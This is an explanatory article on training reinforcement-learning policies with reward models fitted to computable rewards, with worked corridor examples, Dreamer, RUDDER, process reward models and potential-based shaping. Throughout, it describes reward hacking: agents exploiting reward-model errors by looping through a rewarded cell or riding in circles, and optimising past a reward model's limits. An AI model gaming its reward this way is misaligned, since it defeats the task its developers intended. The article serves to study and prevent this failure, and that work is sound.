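# Reward models fitted to known rewards, and the risks of training policies on them

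## Why a reward that can be computed is learned at all

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Sometimes a programmer can write code that computes the reward. The code might read the score of a game, look up the distance between a gripper and a cube in a simulator, or compare a mathematics answer with the correct one. For other tasks nobody knows how to write such code, so developers instead train a neural network on human judgements to predict what people would approve of. A network that predicts reward is called a reward model.

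In a third case, between these two, an exact formula for the reward exists, but developers train a network to reproduce it and then train the agent on the network's predictions. They do this mostly because the formula needs something that is unavailable or impractical to obtain when the agent needs a score. However, the network makes mistakes, and an agent trained hard enough on its predictions can learn to exploit them, which is known as reward hacking.

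### The basic terms

Murphy's (2024) book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop. An agent in some situation, the state s, picks an action a according to its policy, π(a|s), the probability of choosing a in s. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), and the agent receives a reward r = R(s, a). An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end.

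A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, illustrates the terms. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step, except that moving left from cell 0 leaves it there. It earns a reward of 1 for entering cell 4, which ends the episode, and 0 for all other steps.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

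The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy notes that 1 − γ can be read as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. In the corridor, γ is 0.9. The quickest route takes four moves to the right, so the reward arrives as r₃ and the best possible return is 0.9³, or 0.729. An agent that wastes its first move by walking into the wall gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

The value function, V(s) = E[G | s, π], is the average return G that a policy π earns from state s onwards. The advantage compares one action with that average: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in s and then following the policy. Regret compares a whole policy with the best policy, π*. It is J(π*) − J(π), where J is the average true return from the start.

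These are the values of a policy that flips a fair coin at every step of the corridor, and the advantage of moving right under that policy:

| Cell | Value if always moving right | Value under coin flips | Advantage of moving right under coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.275 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.336 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.472 | 0.169 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.288 |

The coin-flipping policy has a regret of 0.729 − 0.275, or 0.454.

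A policy gradient is a common way to bring that number down. The policy is a network with adjustable weights θ, and calculus gives the direction in which to nudge the weights so that a particular action becomes more probable. The method tries an action, estimates its advantage, and moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the advantage:

θ ← θ + η · A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s)

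Here η is a small step size. The update makes an action more probable if it did better than average in its state, and less probable if it did worse. In cell 3 a move right has an advantage of 0.288 and a move left has −0.288, so trying either one makes the policy more likely to move right. Rewards affect the policy only through the advantage, so if a reward model supplies them, its errors matter to the extent that they change which actions look better than average, and by how much.

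The true reward defines the task and is the standard by which people ultimately judge the policy. It is an analytical reward if a formula, a program, a simulator or an answer checker can compute it. The reward model is a learned function that predicts reward from the available input, such as a camera image, a predicted future or a partial proof.

### What the formula cannot score

*Support2Sim* (2026), a paper on building simulated copies of real scenes, uses a reward for a robot arm that has to pick up an object and put it down at a goal. The reward rises in stages as the gripper approaches the object, lines up with it, grasps it, lifts it, carries it over the goal and releases it. Within a stage, terms for distance and orientation reward progress, and closing the fingers earns reward only near the grasp point with the object between them. Such a reward is called dense because it is informative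 at most steps. Computing it requires the positions of the fingers and the object, which are directly available in a simulator, but a camera over a real table records only pixels.

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) tries to bridge that gap by training a network to rank steps of a task by reward, using two camera images and a sentence describing the goal. The researchers recorded the exact reward at each of 169,018 distinct steps, across 770 trajectories, in a simulated copy of their own laboratory and 24 tasks from Meta-World+, a set of simulated manipulation problems. Only the data collection requires the simulator's internal state; afterwards the network works from images and text. On recordings from a real arm, the network produced a plausible reward curve, but the researchers could judge it only by eye because they couldn't compute the exact reward outside the simulator.

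An image also contains less information than the simulator's state. Krack and colleagues report that their model cannot identify the exact frame at which an object slips from the gripper, although two states that look alike can have drastically different true rewards. The state of deformable objects is often hard even to estimate, which is why *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) trained robots from images without using the true state in either the policy's input or the reward. Real-robot reinforcement learning has relied on people to supply the reward or on hand-crafted functions, and according to *RoboReward* (2026) this has greatly limited where it can be used.

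Some agents need scores for situations that never happen. A world model is a network that predicts what would follow from a given action, so that an agent can practise on predicted sequences instead of real ones. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran one such agent, Dreamer 3, on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Its world model compresses the agent's observations into a numerical code and predicts how the code will change. The policy learns from these imagined sequences, with a prediction horizon of 16 steps and a learned value function to account for later rewards. A game's scoring program cannot run on this code because it needs the actual game state. Dreamer 3 therefore fits a reward predictor to the rewards from real play and uses it to score the imagined steps. The policy update is a policy gradient of the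 kind described above, weighted by the return minus the predicted value.

Dreamer 4, the successor, does not play the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) started from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play with a log of game events. They derived yes-or-no rewards for 20 tasks from the log, fitted a reward model to them, and then improved the policy only on imagined sequences that the reward model had scored. The agent obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game. Experienced human players need about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond, and no agent had managed it before from recordings alone. The researchers ruled out real play during training with physical robots in mind, where a half-trained policy can do damage and supplying rewards in real time is difficult.

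Training of this kind builds one learned component on another. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work tuned the predicted dynamics and the predicted reward as a single object. They treat the reward model as a separate source of error.

In other cases the exact reward is available to the agent, but it arrives too late to help much. *Support2Sim* also trained policies on a sparse reward, which is zero at nearly every step. The robot got 1 for success at the final step and nothing otherwise. Language models also commonly get their reward only after the whole response. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) describes how this makes it hard to work out which word choices helped and which hurt, a difficulty known as temporal credit assignment. The same difficulty appears in the corridor.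 Moving right is the better choice in every cell, but when the agent chooses its moves by coin flip, the advantage of moving right in cell 0 is about a tenth of that in cell 3, and random variation between episodes can easily hide it.

An answer checker gives a single verdict on a mathematics solution that may be many lines long. Developers can get a score for each line by training a network to predict the verdict from an unfinished solution. This network is closer to a value function than to a copy of the reward, because it forecasts a reward that is zero until the end. It also has to handle unfinished solutions, and Zhang warns that a reward model trained only on complete responses can score fragments inaccurately because they lie outside its training data.

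Another reason to learn a reward is that the exact one may take too long to compute. Krack and colleagues train their policies for up to a million steps. If each exact reward took one minute to compute, as a detailed physical simulation might, a million of them in sequence would take about 694 days. A network trained on a few thousand of these computations could estimate the rest. Timor and colleagues study a related choice: whether to spend a fixed budget on many practice runs with cheap, noisy rewards or on fewer runs with accurate, expensive ones. Their examples of expensive rewards are human labels and expert evaluation, so their work supports the general reasoning more than the specific case of a slow formula. A network will take more computation than a simple distance formula, and Krack and colleagues chose a small image encoder, with 21 million parameters, to limit that overhead.

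### A known truth to measure against

Finally, some researchers fit a model to a known reward to find out how reward models go wrong, rather than to make up for something the formula lacks.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models directly on exact rewards in small grid worlds and Atari games. They write that one would expect this to give more faithful models than learning from human data, which is noisy and often biased. In one grid world, the true rule rewarded the agent for covering a goal square, but the network learned to output 1 whenever no goal square was visible. The two rules agree almost perfectly on ordinary episodes, because an agent standing on the goal hides it. Since the researchers had the true rule, they could construct images on which the two disagree. One was a grid with no goal, which the network scored close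 to 1.

Other studies use a known reward to imitate the human labeller. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a known reward to generate artificial preferences between pairs of short behaviour clips, then fitted a model to those preferences. They could then check any policy trained on the model against the original reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far one can safely optimise a language model against a reward model, but human labels would have cost too much in the quantities they needed. They instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. This "gold" model is a network with its own flaws, so it is not strictly an analytical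 reward, but within the experiment its output is the true reward by definition, and the researchers can query it as often as they like.

Learning a reward from real human judgements differs from learning a known reward, even when the network and training code are identical. McKinney and colleagues say that reward functions for most real-world tasks are difficult or impossible to specify, which is why researchers ask people for judgements. Those judgements may differ from what people actually want because of haste, bias or disagreement, and the model may also differ from the judgements. When a policy trained on such a model behaves badly, researchers have no exact reward they can use to distinguish between these two sources of error.

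A known reward closes the first gap, so any remaining mismatch between the reward and the model comes from fitting. It also helps researchers diagnose why a trained policy fails. As Michaud and colleagues describe, the reward model may be at fault, or reinforcement learning may have failed to find a good policy for a good reward. Researchers can run the same learning algorithm on the exact reward as a control, as Krack and colleagues did. If the control reliably succeeds and the policy trained on predictions does not, the predictions are probably at fault.

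A known reward rarely isolates fitting errors completely. A model that works from images may fail because the image leaves something out, which better fitting can't fix, and the artificial preferences of McKinney and colleagues contain deliberate randomness. If a model fitted to exact, unbiased rewards still misleads a policy, there is little reason to expect noisy human labels to fix the problem, but a success with exact rewards doesn't show what happens when the labels are wrong. A known reward does reliably allow us to measure the damage. If a faulty model teaches the corridor agent to bump into the wall once before setting off, the agent's return falls from 0.729 to 0.656, a regret of 0.073. We couldn't calculate this regret if the reward were someone's opinion of how well the agent walks, because we wouldn't know the best possible return.

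## Fitting the model to step rewards and to final scores

Fitting a reward model to a known reward is ordinary supervised learning. In the corridor, developers could let the coin-flipping agent play a hundred episodes and record every move as a transition, which consists of the state, the action and the next state. The scoring program labels each transition with its reward. The developers then choose the network's inputs. A network that receives the cell number and the action can reproduce this reward exactly, but one that receives only a picture of the corridor before the move can't, because the picture doesn't show whether the agent will move right from cell 3, which earns 1, or left, which earns 0. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. If the agent is learning at the same time, the developers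 repeat the cycle on transitions from its newer policy.

### Three losses and what they leave open

The simplest loss is the squared error, averaged over the recorded transitions:

L = mean of (R̂(x) − r)²

Here x is the input, r is the label and R̂(x) is the prediction. If inputs that look the same have different labels, the loss is lowest when the prediction is the average of those labels. Suppose a robot earns 1 at the moment a block touches a bin, but the camera angle hides the contact, so the reward is equally likely to belong to any of five similar frames. The best prediction for each frame is then 0.2. This is also the best prediction for frames that always earn 0.2, so the model's output does not distinguish the two cases.

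Developers can instead divide the range of rewards into bins and train the network to output a probability for each bin. Dreamer 3 does this with "two-hot" targets, which split each reward between the two nearest bins. With bins at 0, 0.5 and 1, a reward of 0.7 becomes a weight of 0.6 on the 0.5 bin and 0.4 on the 1 bin, and the weighted average of the bins is 0.7. The network's output can then distinguish an even chance of 0 or 1 from a certain 0.5, although this distinction is lost if the policy receives only the average. Some ambiguity remains between neighbouring bins, because a certain 0.7 has the same target as a 60% chance of 0.5 and a 40% chance of 1.

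A third approach uses comparisons. The usual procedure for language models, as Zhang describes it, learns a reward model from people's comparisons of different outputs. With a known reward, a program can produce the comparisons by adding up the true reward in two clips of behaviour and recording which total is higher. The Bradley–Terry model turns predicted totals into a probability that clip A wins:

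P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R̂(A) − R̂(B)))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner. If the predicted totals are 2 and 1 and the clip with the higher total wins, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Raising the totals to 8 and 4 reduces the loss to 0.02 without changing the ranking. When the better clip always wins, the loss therefore keeps falling as the predicted rewards grow, and their scale depends on when training stops. Random labels can set the scale if the better clip wins with the probability that the formula gives for the true totals, because an overconfident model then incurs a large loss whenever the worse clip wins.

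Comparisons between clips of equal length also don't determine whether a constant has been added to every step's predicted reward. Adding 0.2 per step raises both clips' totals equally, so the loss stays the same, but the best policy might change. In the corridor, the quickest route would then return about 1.42, while an agent that never entered cell 4 would collect 0.2 per step forever, for a discounted total of 2. Developers can determine the constant by comparing clips of different lengths or by fixing the prediction for a step whose reward they know.

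### Actions that nobody took

None of these losses directly constrains the network's predictions for inputs absent from the data. Its predictions on those inputs depend on how it generalises, and some training methods require it to generalise to inputs very different from the data.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, studied teams of agents that share one reward. An agent in such a team cannot easily work out how much its own action contributed. Their algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, gives each agent a difference reward, which is the team's reward minus the average reward the team would have received if that agent had chosen its action afresh from its policy while the others did the same as before:

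ΔRⁱ = R(s, a) − Σ_b πⁱ(b|s) · R(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b)

Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions. The team earned 1 with the action it took and would have earned 0.4 with the other. The agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus the average for the two actions, or 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The 0.4 was never observed, so it has to be calculated. When there is no formula for the reward, Castellini and colleagues train a network to predict it from the state and everyone's actions, by minimizing squared error.

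COMA, an earlier method, makes the same comparison using the action value Q, the return expected after an action. Q is harder to learn than a reward model because Q's training targets include the network's own estimates of later returns, which keep changing as the network and the policies change. A reward model's training target is just the reward that the team received.

The learned-reward version outperformed COMA in two grid worlds, one in which rovers spread out over landmarks and one in which predators pursue a randomly moving prey. With three rovers, it matched a control that used the exact reward, but it fell behind the control as the team grew.

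To find out why, Castellini and colleagues measured prediction errors on two sets of states and actions, one produced by the trained policies and one drawn uniformly from all possibilities. In the predator task, the reward network's errors stayed low on both sets. In the rover task, its errors on the uniform set grew with team size. This probably explains the lost performance, because difference rewards rely on predictions for actions that the policies rarely choose. COMA's errors were generally higher, and in the rover task they grew quickly even on the set produced by the policies.

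In one exception, with larger teams of predators, COMA's value network had very low error but the policies were poor. Castellini and colleagues suggest that the network had settled on the values of a bad policy and kept the agents following it. A reward network cannot fail in quite this way, because the reward for a given transition does not depend on what the agents do next.

The researchers also added noise to the exact rewards before computing the average that the difference reward subtracts. Normal or uniform noise did little harm, probably because positive and negative errors tend to cancel out. Setting some of the rewards to zero did more harm, especially in the rover task, where nearly every step has an informative reward.

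### Rare rewards

Even a reward model without errors may help little in training. In the corridor, a perfect model outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1 along the quickest route, as the formula does, so it is just as hard to work out which early moves mattered. A model gives denser feedback than the reward it copies only if developers fit it to denser targets or smooth the original ones, or if its predictions are wrong.

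Rare rewards are also hard to fit. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) found that the Dreamer 3 reward predictor missed most of the rare rewards in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that awards 1 for each new achievement. In other tasks, missed rewards affected what the agent learned. In a simulated desk task with a large reward for completing each of three jobs in order, the predictor did not reliably predict the reward for the second job, and the agent got stuck after learning the first. A simulated wheel loader often dropped rocks outside the dump truck, and its reward predictor had missed the reward for dumping them inside.

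Lee and colleagues say the model predicts no reward because of how squared error treats near misses, but this can't be the whole explanation. If the reward of 1 arrives at step 4 and the model predicts it at step 5, the model is wrong by 1 at both steps, for a total squared error of 2. Predicting 0 throughout lowers the total to 1, but predicting 0.2 at each of steps 2 to 6 lowers it further, to 0.8. Squared error should therefore lead the model to spread its prediction over nearby steps rather than predict 0 throughout.

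The scale of the rewards may account for some of the difference. Following Dreamer 3, Lee and colleagues compress rewards before fitting them, so that a positive reward r becomes ln(1 + r). Completing a job at the desk earns 300. If a given frame has a one-in-five chance of carrying that reward, the average reward is 60, but averaging the compressed rewards and converting back gives about 2.

They also tried other losses at the desk. Squared error did not solve the problem, and absolute error made performance much worse. This is what one would expect, since absolute error is lowest at the median, and the median is 0 for any frame with less than an even chance of a reward. Larger networks made almost no difference. Training more often on sequences that contained rare rewards helped, but less than the remedy they proposed, which was to smooth the rewards over time before fitting:

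r̃ₜ = Σᵢ fᵢ · rₜ₊ᵢ, where the weights fᵢ add up to 1

With equal weights over five steps, a single reward of 1 becomes five rewards of 0.2. A prediction one step late then overlaps with most of the target, so its error is small. Smoothing with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) or uniform window substantially improved learning speed and final performance in the desk and wheel loader tasks, and in a task where a robot hand rotates a block. These results come from three training runs per setting.

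In Crafter, smoothing improved the prediction of 15 of 19 achievements, but the agent did worse with either of these windows than without smoothing. The windows extend in both directions, so the model has to predict some reward before the event. Lee and colleagues suspected that this produced false positives, where the model predicts reward for behaviour that earns none, and tested this with one-sided windows. A window that used only past rewards performed best, the symmetric one came next, and a window that used only future rewards performed worst. The models that had to anticipate rewards also predicted significant rewards at steps where the true reward was 0. For example, an agent standing beside a diamond may be about to mine it or wander off, so a model that predicts reward before the diamond is mined will often reward an agent that then wanders off.

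Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing over past rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the state includes the recent history. Such smoothing is a form of potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a score assigned to states. But a target that includes future rewards depends on what the policy does next, so the model has no fixed reward function to learn, and its predictions have to change with the policy.

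These results are from 2023 and are for the version of Dreamer 3 available then. The failure does not always occur with rare events, since Dreamer 4 later used a learned reward and occasionally obtained diamonds.

### Spreading a final score over the steps

Sometimes the environment gives only one score, at the end of the episode. Developers can then build denser targets by dividing that score among the steps.

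Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict the episode's final return after every step. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. In this example, the network makes five predictions:

| Step | Predicted return after the step | Change, used as the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | |
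| 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The four changes sum to 0.8, the last prediction minus the first, because every prediction in between is added once and subtracted once. RUDDER also assigns the first prediction, 0.2, to step 1, which brings the total to 1.0. If the true return is 0.9, it adds a correction of −0.1 at the end. Every episode's total therefore equals its true return, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same even if the network divides the credit badly.

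The division does affect the speed of learning. In the ideal case, each step's reward includes the whole expected effect of its action, and the expected future reward is always zero. An agent can then judge an action by averaging its immediate rewards. With an imperfect network, the −0.1 at step 4 might be a prediction error at a moment when nothing important happened. The next change in the prediction would make up for it, so the total would still be right, but the agent would get a spurious penalty followed by a spurious bonus. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose a recurrent network partly because its successive predictions use the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

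A network that predicts well can still give credit to the wrong steps. If the final screen shows the score, for example, the network can predict the score from that screen and give no credit to the actions that earned it. RUDDER reduces this problem by giving the network the differences between successive states. On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, it learned much faster than the standard methods. Its advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games, where its final average score was higher than the baseline's in 29 games and lower in the other 23.

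Another method fits the step rewards directly, by requiring their sum to match the episode's final score G:

L = E[(G − Σₜ R̂(sₜ, aₜ))²]

Many different step rewards can fit the same final scores, because an episode of 1,000 steps provides only one number. If every recorded corridor episode took the quickest route, any four step rewards that sum to 1 would fit perfectly, including (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), (5, −5, 0, 1) and the true rewards (0, 0, 0, 1). More varied episodes rule out some of these solutions.

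Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, propose IRCR, which computes step rewards from episode scores without trying to find out which steps mattered, and so avoids the fitting problem. IRCR rescales the returns so that the worst episode so far scores 0 and the best scores 1. The reward for taking an action in a state is the average score of the past episodes that included that state and action. If that state and action occurred in two episodes, scoring 0.5 and 1, the reward is 0.75. With continuous states, exact repeats almost never happen, so each recorded step gets the score of its own episode. A pointless step in a good episode then gets as much credit as the decisive one, and only averaging over many episodes can distinguish them.

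This crude rule worked well on simulated walking and running tasks in which the researchers withheld the step rewards and gave the agent only their total at the end. A standard algorithm learned nothing useful from the total, but the same algorithm with IRCR learned faster than the other methods they tried, including one that trained a network to decompose the return. They left a proof of convergence to future work.

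Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, combine the two ideas. They select K of an episode's T steps at random, add up the predicted rewards for those steps, scale the sum up by T/K and compare it with the final score:

L_random = E[(G − (T/K) · Σₜ∈I R̂(sₜ, aₜ))²]

Here I is the random selection. This is cheaper for long episodes, and it also changes which solution the model prefers. Ren and colleagues show that the loss equals the full-sum loss plus a penalty on uneven rewards:

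L_random = L + E[T² · Var(R̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))]

Var(R̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within an episode. With K = T, the penalty disappears. With K = 1 and episodes of equal length, the best-fitting reward for a step is the episode score divided by episode length, averaged over the episodes that contain the step. This is the IRCR rule up to scale.

The quickest corridor route, with a final score of 1, shows the effect for K = 2. If the model predicts 0.25 for every step, any two predictions scale up to a total of 1 and the loss is 0. If it predicts the true rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, two random steps scale up to either 0 or 2, and the loss is 1. This episode alone would therefore train the model to divide the reward evenly. Only other episodes, in which the agent makes some of the same moves without reaching cell 4, can correct this.

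Ren and colleagues used K = 64 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps and generally outperformed both RUDDER and IRCR on the same kind of walking and running tasks. On most of these tasks, the method also did better with the penalty than without it. However, the tasks suit the method because the final score was defined as a sum of step rewards, and the hidden rewards were dense, so a preference for even rewards did little harm. The results are weaker evidence about tasks where a single action determines the final score.

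Zhang proposes dividing the final score of a language model's output among its words or phrases with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. A phrase's share is the average change in the score from adding it to the phrases already added, over every order in which the phrases could be added. The shares have a definite meaning, but their definition uses scores for text with phrases missing.

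### Labels from sampled completions

An answer checker can't score an unfinished mathematics solution, so in *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) cut a solution after a given step, have a language model write eight continuations from there, and check the final answers. If six are correct, the step's soft label is 6/8, or 0.75. Its hard label is 1 because at least one answer is correct. The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions this way without human annotation, then used the hard labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

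These labels are called Monte Carlo estimates because they come from random sampling, and with eight samples they are quite noisy. If the true chance of success from some step is 5 per cent, about a third of such steps will get a hard label of 1. Sampling more completions reduces the noise but takes more computation, and a ten-step solution already needs 80 completions at eight per step. *R-PRM* (2025) lists heavy computation, bias and noise among the method's drawbacks.

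More samples would not remove the bias. The share of successful completions estimates the value function of the model that writes them, which is its chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Suppose a solution contains the line "12 × 15 = 170". A capable model may correct the mistake and reach the right answer in six of eight attempts, so the false line gets 0.75. On a very hard problem, a correct first step gets 0 if the model cannot solve the rest. Wang and colleagues deliberately define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and acknowledge that this adds noise. The resulting number is misleading when developers treat it as a measure of whether the step is correct.

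Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared process reward models trained on different labels. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with eight completions per step and once by having a large language model judge each step. They also trained a model on 264,000 samples with human labels. They tested all of them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score combines success on flawed solutions with success on correct ones:

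| Labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Flawed Omni-MATH solutions with the error found | Correct Omni-MATH solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Completions, Qwen data | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Language-model judge, Qwen data | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Human | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The two sets of labels for the Qwen data give the cleanest comparison because they cover the same solutions. The human labels covered different solutions, so part of their advantage may come from the solutions rather than the labels. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets in ProcessBench, the model trained on Qwen's completion labels rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. One would expect this if many sound steps had been labelled 0 because the completing model could not solve the problem. On GSM8K, which has easier school problems,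 the same model had the best F1 score of the four, at 74.0.

Completion labels looked better on a different test, in which the models chose the best of eight solutions and only the final answer counted. The model trained on Qwen's completion labels came first of the three, with an average of 65.9 per cent, and the one trained on human labels came last, with 64.9. The differences are small, and taking the most common answer scored higher than all three, at 66.2. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test doesn't penalise a model for accepting flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Completion labels measure the chance of a correct answer, so they are better suited to a test that scores only the answer.

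Their remedy was to keep a solution only if the completions and the language-model judge agreed on where its first error was. This left about 40 per cent of the data. A model trained on it clearly beat one trained on all the completion labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally on the unfiltered data, but hard labels did substantially better on the filtered data. A correct step is equally correct whether six or eight completions succeed, so much of the extra detail in a soft label reflects how difficult the rest of the problem is for the completing model.

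## Ways of feeding predicted reward to the policy

A fitted reward model outputs a number for each step, and developers have to decide how that number reaches the policy. They can use the prediction instead of the true reward, add it to the true reward with a weight, count it only in episodes that truly succeed, or treat it as a score for the agent's current state and reward only changes in that score. The same wrong prediction can ruin a policy under one arrangement and do little harm under another. In this table, r is the true reward, R̂ the prediction, w a weight and Φ(s) the score of state s:

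| Use of the prediction | Reward for a step | Needed while the policy trains | What a wrong prediction can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | R̂ | The model's inputs | Change the best policy |
| Weighted addition | r + w·R̂ | The true reward and a choice of w | Change the best policy if the error is large enough |
| Payment on confirmed success | R̂ if the episode truly succeeds, otherwise 0 | A true verdict on every episode | Make successful behaviour slow or wasteful |
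| Change in score | r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | The true reward and a score for every state | Slow down learning |

Replacing the true reward with the predicted one is the only option when the true reward is missing during training, as it is for Dreamer 4's imagined sequences. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reserves the term "reward shaping" for methods that keep the true reward and add to it. The standard proofs about shaping cover only these methods, so replacing the reward requires a separate argument that the best policy is still the same.

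### Walking in circles

Suppose a model copies the corridor's reward correctly except for one mistake: it predicts a reward of e every time the agent enters cell 2. A policy trained on the predictions alone could walk straight to the goal, for a predicted return of γe + γ³. It could also step in and out of cell 2 forever:

γe + γ³e + γ⁵e + … = γe / (1 − γ²)

Subtracting γe from both predicted returns leaves γ³e/(1 − γ²) for the loop and γ³ for the goal, so the loop has the higher predicted return whenever e exceeds 1 − γ², which is 0.19 when γ is 0.9. If e is 0.25, the predicted return is 1.184 for the loop and 0.954 for the goal. The loop's true return is 0, so the regret is 0.729, the highest possible true return.

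At γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 0.02, because an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards gains more from an endless loop. An error of 2 per cent of the goal's reward is then enough to keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. Such an error adds at most 0.0004 to the average squared error, so developers could easily overlook it.

In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Bahrpeyma describes, an agent learning to ride a bicycle found such a loop. It got extra reward for progress towards a goal, and learned to ride in circles collecting that reward instead of riding to the goal.

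Adding the prediction to the true reward makes the corridor agent harder to mislead. The goal is now worth 1 + w and each entry to cell 2 is worth w·e, so looping is the best policy only if e exceeds (1 − γ²)(1 + w)/w. With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, this threshold is 0.38, and the error of 0.25 no longer changes the best policy. With γ = 0.99, the weight must be below about 0.086 to prevent the same error from doing so. A weight that small also reduces any useful guidance from the model, and developers who don't know the size of the model's errors can't calculate a safe weight.

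Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, give the bonus a fixed weight and train a second agent to choose the bonus at each step. The second agent's training objective is the true reward that the policy goes on to earn. They tested the method on ten simulated control tasks that give a reward of 1 only for completing the goal, and report better performance than six other algorithms. They argue that the bonus introduces no competing objective, because the second agent optimises only the true reward. Whether this holds depends on how well the second agent has learned, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the two agents converge.

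A gate on success counts the predicted rewards only in episodes that end in cell 4. Endless looping then earns nothing, but the agent can still loop for a while and then finish. Compared with going straight to the goal, one extra loop earns another γ³e and delays the goal reward from γ³ to γ⁵, so it raises the predicted return when e exceeds 1 − γ², as before. With e = 0.25, γ = 0.9 and a limit of 20 moves, the best plan under the gated reward is to enter cell 2 nine times and reach the goal on the last possible move. This plan has a predicted return of 1.14 but a true return of only 0.135.

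Developers could prevent this by counting the bonus for cell 2 only once per episode. A gate also gives the agent no guidance before its first success, when an agent with a sparse reward needs it most. A gate suits tasks where success is already fairly common and a program, such as an answer checker, can confirm it with little compute.

### Rewarding only the change in a score

The corridor loop pays because the agent collects 0.25 on the way into cell 2 and loses nothing on the way out. Potential-based shaping charges for leaving, because it adds only the discounted change in a state's score, or potential:

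F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential of cell 2 is the faulty 0.25 and the potential of every other cell is 0, the agent now earns 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for entering cell 2 and loses 0.25 for leaving it. The agent leaves one step after it enters, so the loss is discounted once more, to 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and exactly cancels the gain. The loop therefore earns nothing however often the agent repeats it, and the direct route earns its true return of 0.729.

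Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works for any potential in any environment. The proof adds up the shaping rewards along an episode of T steps:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and the last cancel, like the intermediate predictions in RUDDER. If the task never ends, the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero as T grows, provided the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero. In both cases, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every policy's return from a starting state s₀, so the differences between their returns stay the same.

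Terminal states must have a potential of zero, or shaping can change which policy is best. Suppose a trapdoor beside cell 0 ends the episode without a reward, and a faulty model gives the trapdoor a potential of 1. An agent that steps through it on the first move earns 0.9 in shaping reward, more than the 0.729 available at the goal. With a potential of zero, the trapdoor earns the agent nothing. The goal needs a potential of zero as well, so the agent's last step subtracts whatever potential it has accumulated. Bahrpeyma credits this condition to later work by Grześ (2017) rather than to the original theorem.

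Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that did not have this form. Bahrpeyma explains that no other kind of reward added to transitions is certain to preserve the best policy in every environment, although some preserve it in particular environments.

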